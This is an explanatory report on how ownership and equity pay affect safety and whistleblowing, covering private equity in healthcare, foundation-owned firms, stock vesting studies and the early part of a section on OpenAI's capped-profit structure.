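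About four in five American hospitals are private nonprofits or government-owned (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024, *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*), so hospitals are a good place to study what happens when a nonprofit becomes for-profit. About 70% of nursing homes are already for-profit, so they are more useful for comparing one kind of investor with another.

### Private equity in nursing homes

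A nursing home's owner can often cut costs without losing income. The government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue, mostly at a daily rate that does not depend on quality, and nursing staff account for about half of operating costs. An owner who expects to keep the home for decades has some reason to protect its reputation, but a private equity fund usually sells within three to seven years. The fund's managers take about 20% of any profit but do not have to cover the same share of a loss.

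*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The study followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government insurance scheme for older Americans. They had usually come after a hospital procedure, and about one in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

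When the researchers compared changes at these homes with changes at other for-profit homes, they found that mortality rose by only about 2% after a fund took over. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To account for this, they used the distance from each patient's address to the nearest homes. Distance strongly affects which home a patient goes to but should have little to do with how ill the patient is.

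As an invented example, suppose 60% of patients who live close to a nursing home owned by private equity go there, compared with 20% of those who live further away, and that 16.7% of the first group die, compared with 16% of the second. The 40-point difference in attendance has produced a 0.7-point difference in deaths, so going to the home raises a patient's risk of death by 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75 percentage points. With the real data, this method gave an 11% increase in mortality, or roughly 18 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients.

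Staff cuts probably explain part of the increase in deaths. Nursing assistants, who help patients move about and keep clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a fund took over. The homes added registered nurses, who do the more medical work, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among patients at lower risk. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most at homes with heavy financial obligations.

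The nursing home chain HCR ManorCare shows how a buyout can leave less money for care. The Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought it in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to pay rent on them. A Washington Post investigation found that care deteriorated after the sale. The chain could not keep up with its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy in 2018. An AI developer that has promised years of payments for computing power also has large fixed costs, although it took them on to expand, not to pay its owners.

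The study left out nonprofit homes, so it does not show that for-profit homes are more dangerous than nonprofit ones. The funds tended to buy homes with low ratings, but the results did not suggest that these homes were already getting worse before the sale. The harm was uneven, and a few kinds of patient did slightly better under private equity.

Residents who stay for months or years seem to do worse too. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 homes that private equity funds had bought with 9,562 other for-profit homes. After the purchase, long-stay residents in the fund-owned homes made more emergency visits and had more hospital stays that good care might have prevented.

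The effect of private equity ownership on nursing homes depends on local competition. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* found that homes owned by private equity firms competed harder than other homes where they had strong rivals and exploited their market position more where they did not. They also responded more strongly to a policy that helped consumers compare homes. Private equity firms apparently pursue whatever the market rewards more aggressively than other owners do.

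### Why some hospital studies find harm and others do not

Private equity purchases have also harmed hospital patients. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity funds had bought with 259 similar hospitals. It examined about 4.8 million Medicare stays between 2009 and 2019 for complications that guidelines list as preventable, such as falls and infections.

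A later study by a team that included all three researchers compared deaths in emergency departments at 49 private equity hospitals and 293 others. Miller described the study in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* when it came out in September 2025. The table shows, for both studies, how much more each rate rose at the private equity hospitals than at the comparison hospitals.

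| Outcome | Rate per 10,000 before the purchase | Additional change after it |
|---|---|---|
| All complications studied | About 18 stays | 4.6 more (25%) |
| Falls | About 7 stays | 1.9 more (27%) |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | About 4 stays | 1.5 more (38%) |
| Infections after certain operations | 10.8 operations | 16 more (148%), but possibly due to chance |
| Deaths in the emergency department | 52 visits | 7 more (13%) |

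Infections from central lines, which are tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein, rose even though the hospitals were inserting 16% fewer of them. Staffing is again a likely cause. After the purchases, spending on emergency department salaries fell by 18% compared with the other hospitals, and the number of full-time employees across the hospital fell by about 12%.

Other measures of mortality did not get worse. Kannan and colleagues found no difference in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*, the later study found no significant change in intensive care deaths, although the hospitals were also transferring more patients elsewhere. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* found lower mortality among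 heart attack patients after private equity purchases. Kannan and colleagues suggested that the hospitals might have been treating healthier patients.

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found little change in quality when nonprofit hospitals became for-profit. They compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not, according to Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014). Profit margins rose by 1.8 percentage points more at the converted hospitals. Scores for following recommended procedures rose by about 6 points in both groups, and changes in mortality did not differ significantly. Jha concluded that ownership status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care, according to Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

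These results probably differ from those on private equity largely because of debt and the hospitals' finances before the sale. Private equity paid for only about 20% of the conversions that Herpfer and colleagues recorded between 1991 and 2019. Nonprofits often convert after years of financial trouble, sometimes as a last resort before closing, so the new owner's money may offset the harm from the profit motive. Private equity funds are more likely to buy hospitals in good financial health, because these can carry more debt. Such hospitals have less need for the new owner's money, and they have to make new interest payments after the sale.

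The studies also measured different things. Joynt's study relied largely on mortality and on whether staff followed recommended procedures, so it could have missed an increase in falls or infections. Its result makes a large rise in deaths unlikely, but the margin of error allowed for up to 20 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. That is nearly three times the increase that the 2025 study found in emergency departments, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because most emergency patients are not seriously ill.

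### What hospitals stop doing when they become for-profit

Conversion seems to affect whom a hospital serves more clearly than how many of its patients die. Hospitals that convert differ from those that don't, so Herpfer and colleagues used changes in state laws that made conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. If these laws affected patients only by preventing conversions, any difference in care between hospitals facing strict and lax laws would come from ownership. They studied 5,064 hospitals, 509 of which converted.

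The converted hospitals spent less on their emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the insurance for people with low incomes, which pays hospitals poorly. They performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Patient satisfaction fell, and emergency rooms at nearby nonprofits got busier. The hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees. Joynt's team had found no significant change in the proportion of Medicaid patients, but it studied a shorter period and did not use the state laws to account for hospitals' reasons for converting. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, similarly found that 66 hospitals' share of the market for Medicaid births fell by 12% after private equity bought them.

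Nonprofit hospitals have to provide many of the services that converted hospitals cut, or they could lose their exemption from federal tax. Herpfer and colleagues argued that the tax code therefore helps keep nonprofit hospitals to their purpose, much as shareholders do at an ordinary company. Converted hospitals did not become more profitable overall, because they paid more tax and received less public support. A public benefit corporation pays ordinary taxes, so an AI company with that status has no exemption to lose if it neglects its purpose.

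*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety culture. It found that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals considered their staffing unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofit ones. Nurses at for-profit hospitals were also more likely to doubt that management would resolve safety concerns. People who expect nothing to change have less incentive to report a hazard, as Reason found in aviation. The for-profit hospitals had higher profit margins, so a lack of money does not explain the shortage of nurses.

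However, that study compared different hospitals at one point in time, and the for-profit ones were less likely to be large or to be major teaching hospitals. Such comparisons can also favour for-profit hospitals. In *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, 6.3% of heart attack patients died in for-profit hospitals and 6.5% in nonprofit ones, although the for-profit hospitals' patients were more likely to need readmission within a month.

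### Doctors who sold their practices

A practice jointly owned by its doctors is the nearest medical equivalent of a professional partnership. Many of these doctors, like accountants, have sold to private equity. *Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices* (Singh, Song and colleagues, 2022) compared 578 acquired practices in dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology with 2,874 similar independent ones. After the sale, the acquired practices saw more new patients, and spending rose. *Private Equity Acquisition of Gastroenterology Practices and Colonoscopy Price and Quality* found that prices rose by 4.5% and spending per doctor by 16%, with no improvement in the quality of colonoscopies.

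Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, looked for harm to 24,397 Medicare patients whose family doctors worked at practices that private equity firms bought. They compared each patient with up to five similar people who had other doctors. Hospital admissions, including those that good primary care might have prevented, did not change meaningfully, and emergency visits fell by about 1.4%.

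This is fairly good evidence against a large effect within 18 months of the sale, the period the main analysis covered. Poor treatment of diabetes or high blood pressure can take much longer to put someone in hospital. Still, private equity does not seem equally dangerous everywhere. A fund that buys a specialist practice can earn more by raising prices and seeing more patients. At a nursing home, where the government sets most of the rates, cutting costs is more tempting.

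A private equity fund can also disrupt a practice by selling it. Berquist, Klarnet and Dafny (2025), in *Sale of Private Equity–Owned Physician Practices and Physician Turnover*, studied 1,215 doctors. Those whose private equity owners had sold the practice were 16.5 percentage points more likely than similar doctors to be working elsewhere within two years. Doctors who come and go will find it harder to notice when a colleague's standards slip than the old investment-bank partners did, though none of these studies measured this.

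### Foundations that control companies

In northern Europe, some nonprofit foundations control large commercial companies. This structure is closer to OpenAI's than a nonprofit hospital's is. Danish examples include the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Thomsen and Kavadis's *Enterprise Foundations* also lists the German engineering company Bosch and India's Tata Group.

The founder usually sets up the foundation with an irrevocable gift of shares in the company. The foundation's board typically chooses its own successors, and the charter normally makes keeping the company the foundation's most important aim. The foundation votes its shares as any controlling shareholder would, and it can spend its dividends on charity or reinvest them. Outside investors may own the rest of the company. The founder's grandchildren can sit on the board, but they cannot sell the foundation's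 shares and keep the money. This arrangement nearly meets Glaeser and Shleifer's condition that the founder must not be able to take the profits later.

Managers of foundation-owned companies apparently do not become lazy, even though nobody with a personal stake is pressing them for profit. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, examined the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that those with foundation owners performed slightly better than the others.

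*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-controlled Danish companies with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. On average, equity funded 52% of assets at the foundation-controlled companies and 42% at the others. A company with 52% equity could lose half the value of its assets before exhausting that equity. After adjusting for size, industry and profitability, the gap was 11 percentage points relative to all other companies and 6 points relative to family companies.

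Managers were also less likely to leave foundation companies, but the difference shrank or disappeared after a year of losses. The researchers thought a foundation's board might find it easier to dismiss a failing manager than a family would, since the family may have to dismiss a relative.

The most striking difference was that foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. But founders often create the foundation late in life or in their wills, perhaps 30 years after starting the business. Companies that failed in their first decade never had the chance to become foundation-owned, which biases the comparison in favor of foundation ownership.

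Thomsen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying only companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. The remaining problem is that founders choose this structure. A cautious founder with a profitable company and little debt may be unusually likely to create a foundation, in which case the caution came before the change of ownership. The researchers acknowledged this and did not claim to have shown cause and effect.

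Family companies were about as likely as foundation companies to avoid closure or a takeover, once the researchers allowed for other differences. This suggests that having an owner who intends to stay may matter more than having a nonprofit one. The Carlsberg Foundation funds some of the research in this field, and its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes one such project. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a generally favourable review from Copenhagen Business School, still warned that good governance "cannot be taken for granted".

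A company controlled by a nonprofit is different from a nonprofit. A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders, and its tax exemption depends partly on what it does for patients. Novo Nordisk is a for-profit company with outside shareholders, and its parent foundation has more to give away when the company sells more drugs. The OpenAI Foundation also gains when OpenAI's value rises. The evidence that nonprofit hospitals serve more poor patients is therefore a weak basis for expecting a foundation to make a commercial company put safety before sales.

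Foundations do not like to dilute their control by selling shares, so Thomsen and colleagues thought foundation ownership worked best for companies that could pay for much of their own expansion. The leading AI developers have needed enormous amounts of outside money. A foundation that controls one of them must either let the company grow more slowly than its rivals or accept investors and depend on them for further funding.

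Low debt and patient owners should make it easier for a company to delay a product, because a missed launch is less likely to ruin it. But a company can survive for a long time while harming people if it does not have to pay for the harm. Carlsberg has brewed beer since 1847, for example, but its survival does not show how much harm alcohol does. The Danish researchers measured debt, manager turnover and company survival, but not accidents or injuries, so their results are better evidence that foundation ownership helps companies survive than that it protects other people from harm.

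## Studies of stock pay, vesting and willingness to report problems

Even a company with patient owners depends on its staff to report problems, and staff who hold its shares may lose money by reporting them. Researchers have used company records and experiments to study whether stock pay makes executives take more risk and whether it keeps employees quiet. Most of the work on reporting concerns accounting fraud. Revealing fraud usually lowers the share price, but a safety warning may not.

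### How stock pay works

An employee can sell unrestricted stock as soon as she receives it. Restricted stock becomes hers only when it vests, which requires her to meet a condition such as staying for another four years. An option gives her the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, and usually has to vest too. If the strike price is $20 and the share trades at $30, the option is "in the money" because she gains $10 by using it. If the strike price were $40, the option would be "out of the money" and she would have no reason to use it.

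The table shows what 1,000 shares or options would bring her at three share prices.

| Type of pay | Share price $15 | Share price $30 | Share price $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted stock | $15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Restricted stock, if she stays until it vests | $15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Restricted stock, if she leaves first | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vested options with a strike price of $30 | $0 | $0 | $15,000 |
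| Vested options with a strike price of $5 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |

Options with a strike price close to the current share price give their holder a reason to gamble. Suppose the share price is $30 and a risky launch is equally likely to move it to $45 or $15. The launch would not change the average value of 1,000 shares, but it would raise the average payout on 1,000 options with a $30 strike price from nothing to $7,500. Options with a $5 strike price behave almost like shares. Someone who joined a successful AI company early may hold options with a similarly low strike price, and could lose a lot if the share price fell.

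### What an objection can cost

Suppose an engineer has $4 million of shares, half of them unvested, and is thinking of objecting to a launch. She believes that objecting would add 20 percentage points to her chance of leaving before the rest vest, because her managers might fire her or make her job unpleasant. The expected cost of objecting is 20% of $2 million, or $400,000.

Before her shares vest, an employee who raises an objection risks forfeiting them, an expected loss of $400,000 on her $4 million. If the objection becomes public and the share price falls by 5%, she also loses $180,000 of the $3.6 million she could still expect to keep, which brings the total to $580,000. Once all her shares have vested, she no longer risks forfeiting them, unless her contract lets the company cancel vested shares, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did. The same fall in the share price would still cost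 her $200,000.

An employee who knows about a hidden problem could sell her shares before the price falls, but this may be illegal insider trading. At a private company, she may also have no buyer until the next tender offer.

### Chief executives and risk

Stock options seem to make some chief executives less careful about their products. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied data from 2004 to 2011 on 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Throwing caution to the wind* (2015) reported that a company was more likely to recall a product if options had made up a larger share of its chief executive's pay over the previous two years. The researchers thought that options led executives to favour aggressiveness over thoroughness, which caused mistakes in design and production.

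The link was weaker for long-serving executives and more or less absent for founders. The researchers suggested that founders want to protect their companies for reasons other than money. A founder may also already own so much stock that a few more options make no difference. Either explanation could apply to the founders who control several leading AI developers, but the second gives no reason to expect them to be careful.

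The study has two weaknesses as evidence about safety. Boards that want a company to take risks may choose both an aggressive chief executive and a pay package full of options. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure. A company has to notice a fault and act on it before it recalls anything, so a company that hid its faults would have a better record.

Chief executives' large stockholdings did not protect their banks from the 2008 crisis. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 95 American banks whose chief executives had, at the median, stock and options worth eight times their annual pay. Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse, which is the opposite of what would be expected if these holdings had made chiefs careful about their banks' survival. A bank whose chief stood to gain one standard deviation more from a rise in the share price had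 a return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for differences such as the banks' size, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that options or cash bonuses had done harm.

Few of the chief executives sold their shares, so they apparently did not see the crisis coming. They lost an average of $31.5 million each on their shares, although the median loss was $5.1 million. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had held more than $1 billion of stock and options at the end of 2006, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had held $911.5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the chief executives had taken risks they thought were good for shareholders and for themselves.

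A study of Bear Stearns and Lehman discussed by Bhagat and Bolton (2011), however, held that the structure of executives' payoffs might well have influenced their risk-taking. Those executives had already taken large sums out of their banks through cash bonuses and share sales. An executive who has already taken out $200 million can lose the rest of their fortune in a crash and still consider the risk worthwhile.

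Both sides asked whether executives served their shareholders. The theory of limited liability predicts that an executive who serves shareholders faithfully may still expose everyone else to harm. Fahlenbrach and Stulz noted earlier research suggesting that tying bankers' pay more closely to the share price could make the financial system less stable.

### What happens when shares vest

The date when executives can sell their stock matters, as well as the amount they own. This is hard to show by comparing companies, because boards write pay contracts with the company's prospects in mind. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) avoids this problem by measuring how much of a chief executive's stock and options vested in each quarter. The board had usually set those vesting dates several years earlier, when it could hardly have known how business would be going in a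 given quarter.

One study used 26,724 quarterly observations from 2006 to 2010. When more of the chief executive's equity vested, he sold more shares and the company's spending on research and equipment grew more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with a reduction equal to 11% of the average company's investment rate. At the median company this was about $1.8 million a year, which is small, though the board might have prevented a larger reduction.

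Chief executives also seemed to create favorable conditions for selling their shares. In quarters when more equity vested, companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts and to narrowly beat analysts' expectations. The executives concentrated their sales in the days just after the good news.

Edmans and colleagues found neither the lower operating costs nor the faster sales growth that one might expect if the cuts had been part of a general drive to reduce waste. The results also held when they counted only equity that the board had granted at least two years earlier, which makes it less likely that boards had timed the vesting to coincide with a slowdown. Even so, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) acknowledges how difficult it is to show that actions like these reduce a company's long-term value.

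As with research, a company pays for safety testing now and sees any benefit much later. An AI executive who is about to sell shares could therefore be tempted to cut testing. A tender offer might tempt hundreds of people at once, as might the end of the ban on staff selling shares after a stock market listing. The company's ownership could also matter, because Edmans and colleagues found that the effect was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond the next quarter's earnings.

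### Stock options for ordinary employees

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that stock pay discourages employees from reporting problems. The study started with 784 class-action lawsuits in which shareholders accused 663 American companies of misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. The alleged violations covered 1,243 company-years, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The comparison group was all the other companies in a large database of executive pay.

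They then measured how many options each company had granted to its rank-and-file staff. Posner (2016) gave the averages:

| Companies and period | Options granted to staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
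| Accused companies with no whistleblower, during the misreporting | 2.44% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |

Employees' accumulated options showed the same pattern. They covered 6.14% of the shares at accused companies without a whistleblower and 3.47% at those with one. A whistleblower here means an employee who went to a regulator or the press.

Call and colleagues concluded that companies were using stock options to discourage employees from exposing misreporting. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees' options are worth more while it continues. Co-author Shivaram Rajgopal called it "a straightforward story" in which companies pay people not to speak up.

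The researchers admitted that their evidence was circumstantial, since they could not observe why anyone had kept quiet. In a published discussion of their paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan found the evidence puzzling in several respects and thought further research would have to rule out other explanations.

There are several such explanations. The accused companies were already granting more options than the others before they began to misreport, and this accounts for well over half of the gap between 2.49% and 1.62%. They may have been the kind of ambitious, fast-growing company that pays in options and also gets into trouble. Employees are also more willing to accept options when the share price is rising, as it often does during a fraud. Some companies may have had no whistleblower because no employee knew about the fraud.

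The amounts also look too small to buy many people's silence. At a company worth $1 billion with 1,000 employees, granting options on 2.49% of the shares instead of 1.62% would give the average employee options on an extra $8,700 of stock. If the share price rose by 20%, she would make $1,740. Giving this to every employee would be an expensive way to influence the few who know about the fraud, although a company could give those few much more than the average. At a leading AI company, where an engineer may have millions of dollars in shares, the financial motive to stay silent could be hundreds of times stronger.

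Options may also draw employees into misconduct. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarised research by Kip Holderness, Adrienna Huffman and Melissa Lewis-Western. They found that companies that increased their staff's options did more to make their earnings look better, for example by producing too many goods or giving customers overly easy credit. Ordinary employees are well placed to do this because they run the processes involved.

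The effect was stronger in companies with fewer employees. The researchers suggested that each person's effort counts for more there and that colleagues can monitor one another better. In Kandel and Lazear's theory of partnerships, peer pressure works under these conditions, but here it may have helped to mislead investors. The effect was weaker in companies with more independent boards, which suggests that directors can offset some of the harm.

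Senior executives' pay also seems to matter for their subordinates' conduct. In *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022) found that accounting staff's pay was more strongly linked to the quality of their reports at companies whose top executives had more to gain from misreporting. An accountant may struggle to correct the figures if her boss's bonus depends on them.

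### Experiments on vesting and reporting

In experiments, researchers can assign pay at random, which avoids the problem that companies choose how to pay people. But experiments are limited because participants usually say what they would do in a hypothetical case.

*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted with unrestricted stock. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report when large rewards for whistleblowing were available, but could discourage them from reporting when they were not. This fits an engineer's financial incentives fairly well. An engineer who cannot sell has to bear the fall in the share price, and a large enough reward makes up for it. An engineer with unrestricted stock can instead sell quietly before anyone discovers the problem.

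A draft study of stock options gives less support to the idea that unvested pay discourages employees from reporting problems. For *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received options from an employer, most of them managers or executives. The participants read about a department manager whose pay is about 80% options. The manager discovers that the head of the division is recording expenses as assets, which overstates profits.

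The researchers varied the options' vesting schedule and strike price. The first quarter of the options would vest either the next day or in four years, with more vesting each year after that. The share price was always $30, and the strike price was either $20, which put the options in the money, or $40, which put them out of the money. Participants rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

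Scheetz and colleagues found that people whose valuable options would vest the next day were the most willing to report, with an average score of 6.04. If unvested pay discouraged reporting, this group should have been tempted to wait. People whose options were out of the money and four years from vesting came next, at 5.80, and the other two groups averaged about 5.5. The researchers had expected people to act when they had something concrete to lose, and also when they were far enough from the money to think about principles. Only the first part of this prediction was statistically supported.

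How long people had to wait for their options to vest made hardly any difference overall to their willingness to report problems. Among people whose options were in the money, those with four years to wait were less willing to report than those with one day, which fits the view that unvested pay discourages reporting. But the pattern was reversed when the options were out of the money.

People with options were also about as willing to report as a comparison group of 216 salaried employees. The comparison group averaged 5.85, and people with options averaged 5.69. The researchers took this as support for Sloan's doubts, but the support is weak because 57% of the comparison group had held options at some time.

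The experiment used an anonymous hotline, which limits what it can show about vesting. An employee who reports anonymously has less reason to expect dismissal, so the risk of the largest cost in the engineer's example, losing $400,000 by leaving, mostly disappears. An engineer who objects to a launch in a meeting is not anonymous, and even an anonymous report may not hide her identity if only six people know about a failed test.

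The researchers also asked participants whose options were about to vest whether they would sell their stock if they discovered the fraud. About 65% said yes, and most knew that this would be insider trading. They were no less willing to report the fraud than the others, so for many of them selling would add to reporting rather than replace it.

The same three researchers later studied restricted stock in *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, 2022). People at public companies were more willing to report problems when their stock took longer to vest, while people at private companies were more willing when it vested sooner. If this holds for AI companies, a long vesting period would do more harm to reporting at OpenAI, which is still private, than at Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded. That would make some sense, since staff at a private company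 have fewer chances to sell their shares and may feel more dependent on their employer.

Vesting did not always keep people quiet in these experiments. Its effect seems to depend on whether the stock is worth anything, whether the holder can sell it, and what she would get for reporting. No participant risked millions of dollars of their own money.

### Whether safety warnings work like reports of fraud

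A report of fraud nearly always hurts shareholders in the short run, because it reveals that the company is worth less than they thought, but a safety warning before a launch may protect the share price. Suppose an engineer holds $4 million of vested shares, and reporting a problem would delay a launch and lower the share price by 2%, costing her $80,000. If she stays silent, there is a 5% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, for an expected loss of $100,000. She is better off reporting the problem, as long as she keeps her job and cannot sell before the accident.

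If other people would bear most of the damage, the same accident might lower the share price by only 20%. Silence would then cost her $40,000 on average, which is now less than the delay would cost her. Her shares give her a financial reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company, but not those that would mainly hurt strangers.

An employee runs the same risk of losing unvested shares whatever she reports, so the findings on vesting should apply to safety more directly than the findings on share prices. Safety warnings and fraud reports also differ legally. Someone who reports a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. This scheme began only in August 2011, so it can have had little effect on the cases Call and colleagues studied. An engineer who thinks a model needs another month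 of testing may be describing something legal, and she may be wrong about the need for more testing.

The laboratory experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) came closer to the case of an AI accident, because the wrongdoing benefited the firm at the expense of the public. Rewards made people considerably more likely to report it and did little to weaken their other motives. The prospect of being judged by others encouraged reporting when the public could see the harm and discouraged it when the public could not. That prospect may therefore discourage warnings about accidents that have not happened yet, since a successful warning prevents the harm that the public would have seen.

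Money may matter less to people who object on moral grounds. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey in which concern for others was the strongest predictor of whistleblowing, while people who cared more about loyalty were less likely to blow the whistle. Staff at an AI company may well believe in its mission and feel loyal to their team, so their shares may be only one of several reasons to keep quiet.

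Offering money can also change how people think about whether to report. NC State University (2015) described an experiment in which some participants considered a reward for reporting fraud from the start and others did not. When the researchers raised the amount, only the first group became more willing to report. Eileen Taylor, one of the researchers, thought that the first offer had turned a moral question into a financial one, so a reward that seemed too small might discourage people from reporting. She advised companies to focus on protecting employees from retaliation.

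Another experiment, *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, suggests that financial rewards do not make up for a lack of protection from retaliation. When the threat of retaliation was low, they increased people's trust in the organisation, and with it their willingness to report, but they made no significant difference to trust when the threat was high.

Very large whistleblower rewards might make hazards harder to find. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng built a model in which a manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, when the reward is moderate, the manager shares the information and the worker usually fixes the problem. When it is very large, the worker would rather report the problem to the authorities, so the manager tells nobody. This result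 is purely theoretical, but an AI company could easily behave this way by restricting access to its test results.

### Deferral, clawbacks and safety bonuses

Companies can defer executives' pay until after the consequences of their decisions appear. The evidence on whether this makes executives more careful is mixed. In favour of deferral, Edmans and colleagues cited research by Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal, which found that shareholders' proposals to link executives' pay to the long term improved companies' long-run performance. Edmans and colleagues also cited a study which found that companies invested less after a change in accounting rules led them to bring forward the vesting of their options.

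The main evidence against relying on deferred pay comes from banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that about 40% of the average bank chief executive's bonus for 2006 was in equity that would not vest for several years. The executives still took risks that ruined some of their banks. An executive with deferred pay can lose money when a risk turns out badly, but the deferral will not deter him if he thinks the risk is worth taking.

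Deferring pay also has a drawback that matters more for ordinary staff. In a theoretical model by Volker Laux, which Edmans and colleagues discuss, unvested equity can make a chief executive more short-sighted because he does whatever is necessary to avoid being fired and losing it. An engineer with $2 million in unvested equity has the same reason to keep her managers happy.

A company could reduce this problem by letting employees keep their shares if they leave but making them wait to sell. Suppose the engineer owned all $4 million outright but could not sell for eight years. Objecting to a launch would no longer put $400,000 at risk, and she would still lose money if an accident damaged the company in the meantime. In Gilroy's article, Wowak similarly suggested that chief executives could be required to hold their stock for several years after exercising an option. However, employees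 could then join a rival without losing their shares, and discouraging such departures is one of the main reasons companies use vesting schedules.

A clawback lets a company take back pay it has already awarded. Suppose an executive can earn an extra $300,000 by hiding a failed safety test, but the company would cancel $1 million of his deferred pay if it found out within five years. With a 20% chance of discovery, he expects to lose $200,000, so he still has a financial reason to hide the test. That reason disappears if the chance is 40%, because he then expects to lose $400,000. It is also much easier for the company to cancel money it still holds than to recover money he has spent or given to his wife, a problem that arose with some of the bankers who faced personal liability.

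A clawback lets a company recover pay, but only after events specified in its terms. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay when corrected accounts show it was too high. A dangerous AI model would not trigger that rule if the accounts were accurate. A company could add a safety clause, but a broad one could punish honest mistakes or give managers another way to threaten people who object. A clause that covered only the concealment of hazards would largely avoid both problems.

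The obvious measures for a safety bonus can be misleading. In 2010, an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The next year, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its rate of recorded incidents and their potential severity. The company paid its executives part of their safety bonuses, which they gave away after a public outcry.

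Rewarding low incident counts also gives people a reason not to report incidents. A bonus for few incidents would have penalised British Airways crews for becoming more open about their mistakes. An AI company that rewarded teams for few failed tests might get fewer failures because the teams ran easier tests. It could instead reward them for finding serious failures before launch, but someone without a stake in the launch date would have to decide which failures were serious.

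## OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 OpenAI limited what investors and staff could earn and put a nonprofit board in control of the company. Economic theory suggests both measures as remedies when owners can profit by risking other people's safety. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the limits on earnings but kept the nonprofit in control, on conditions that two state attorneys general had negotiated.

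### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computers and staff, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the returns but did not run the business.

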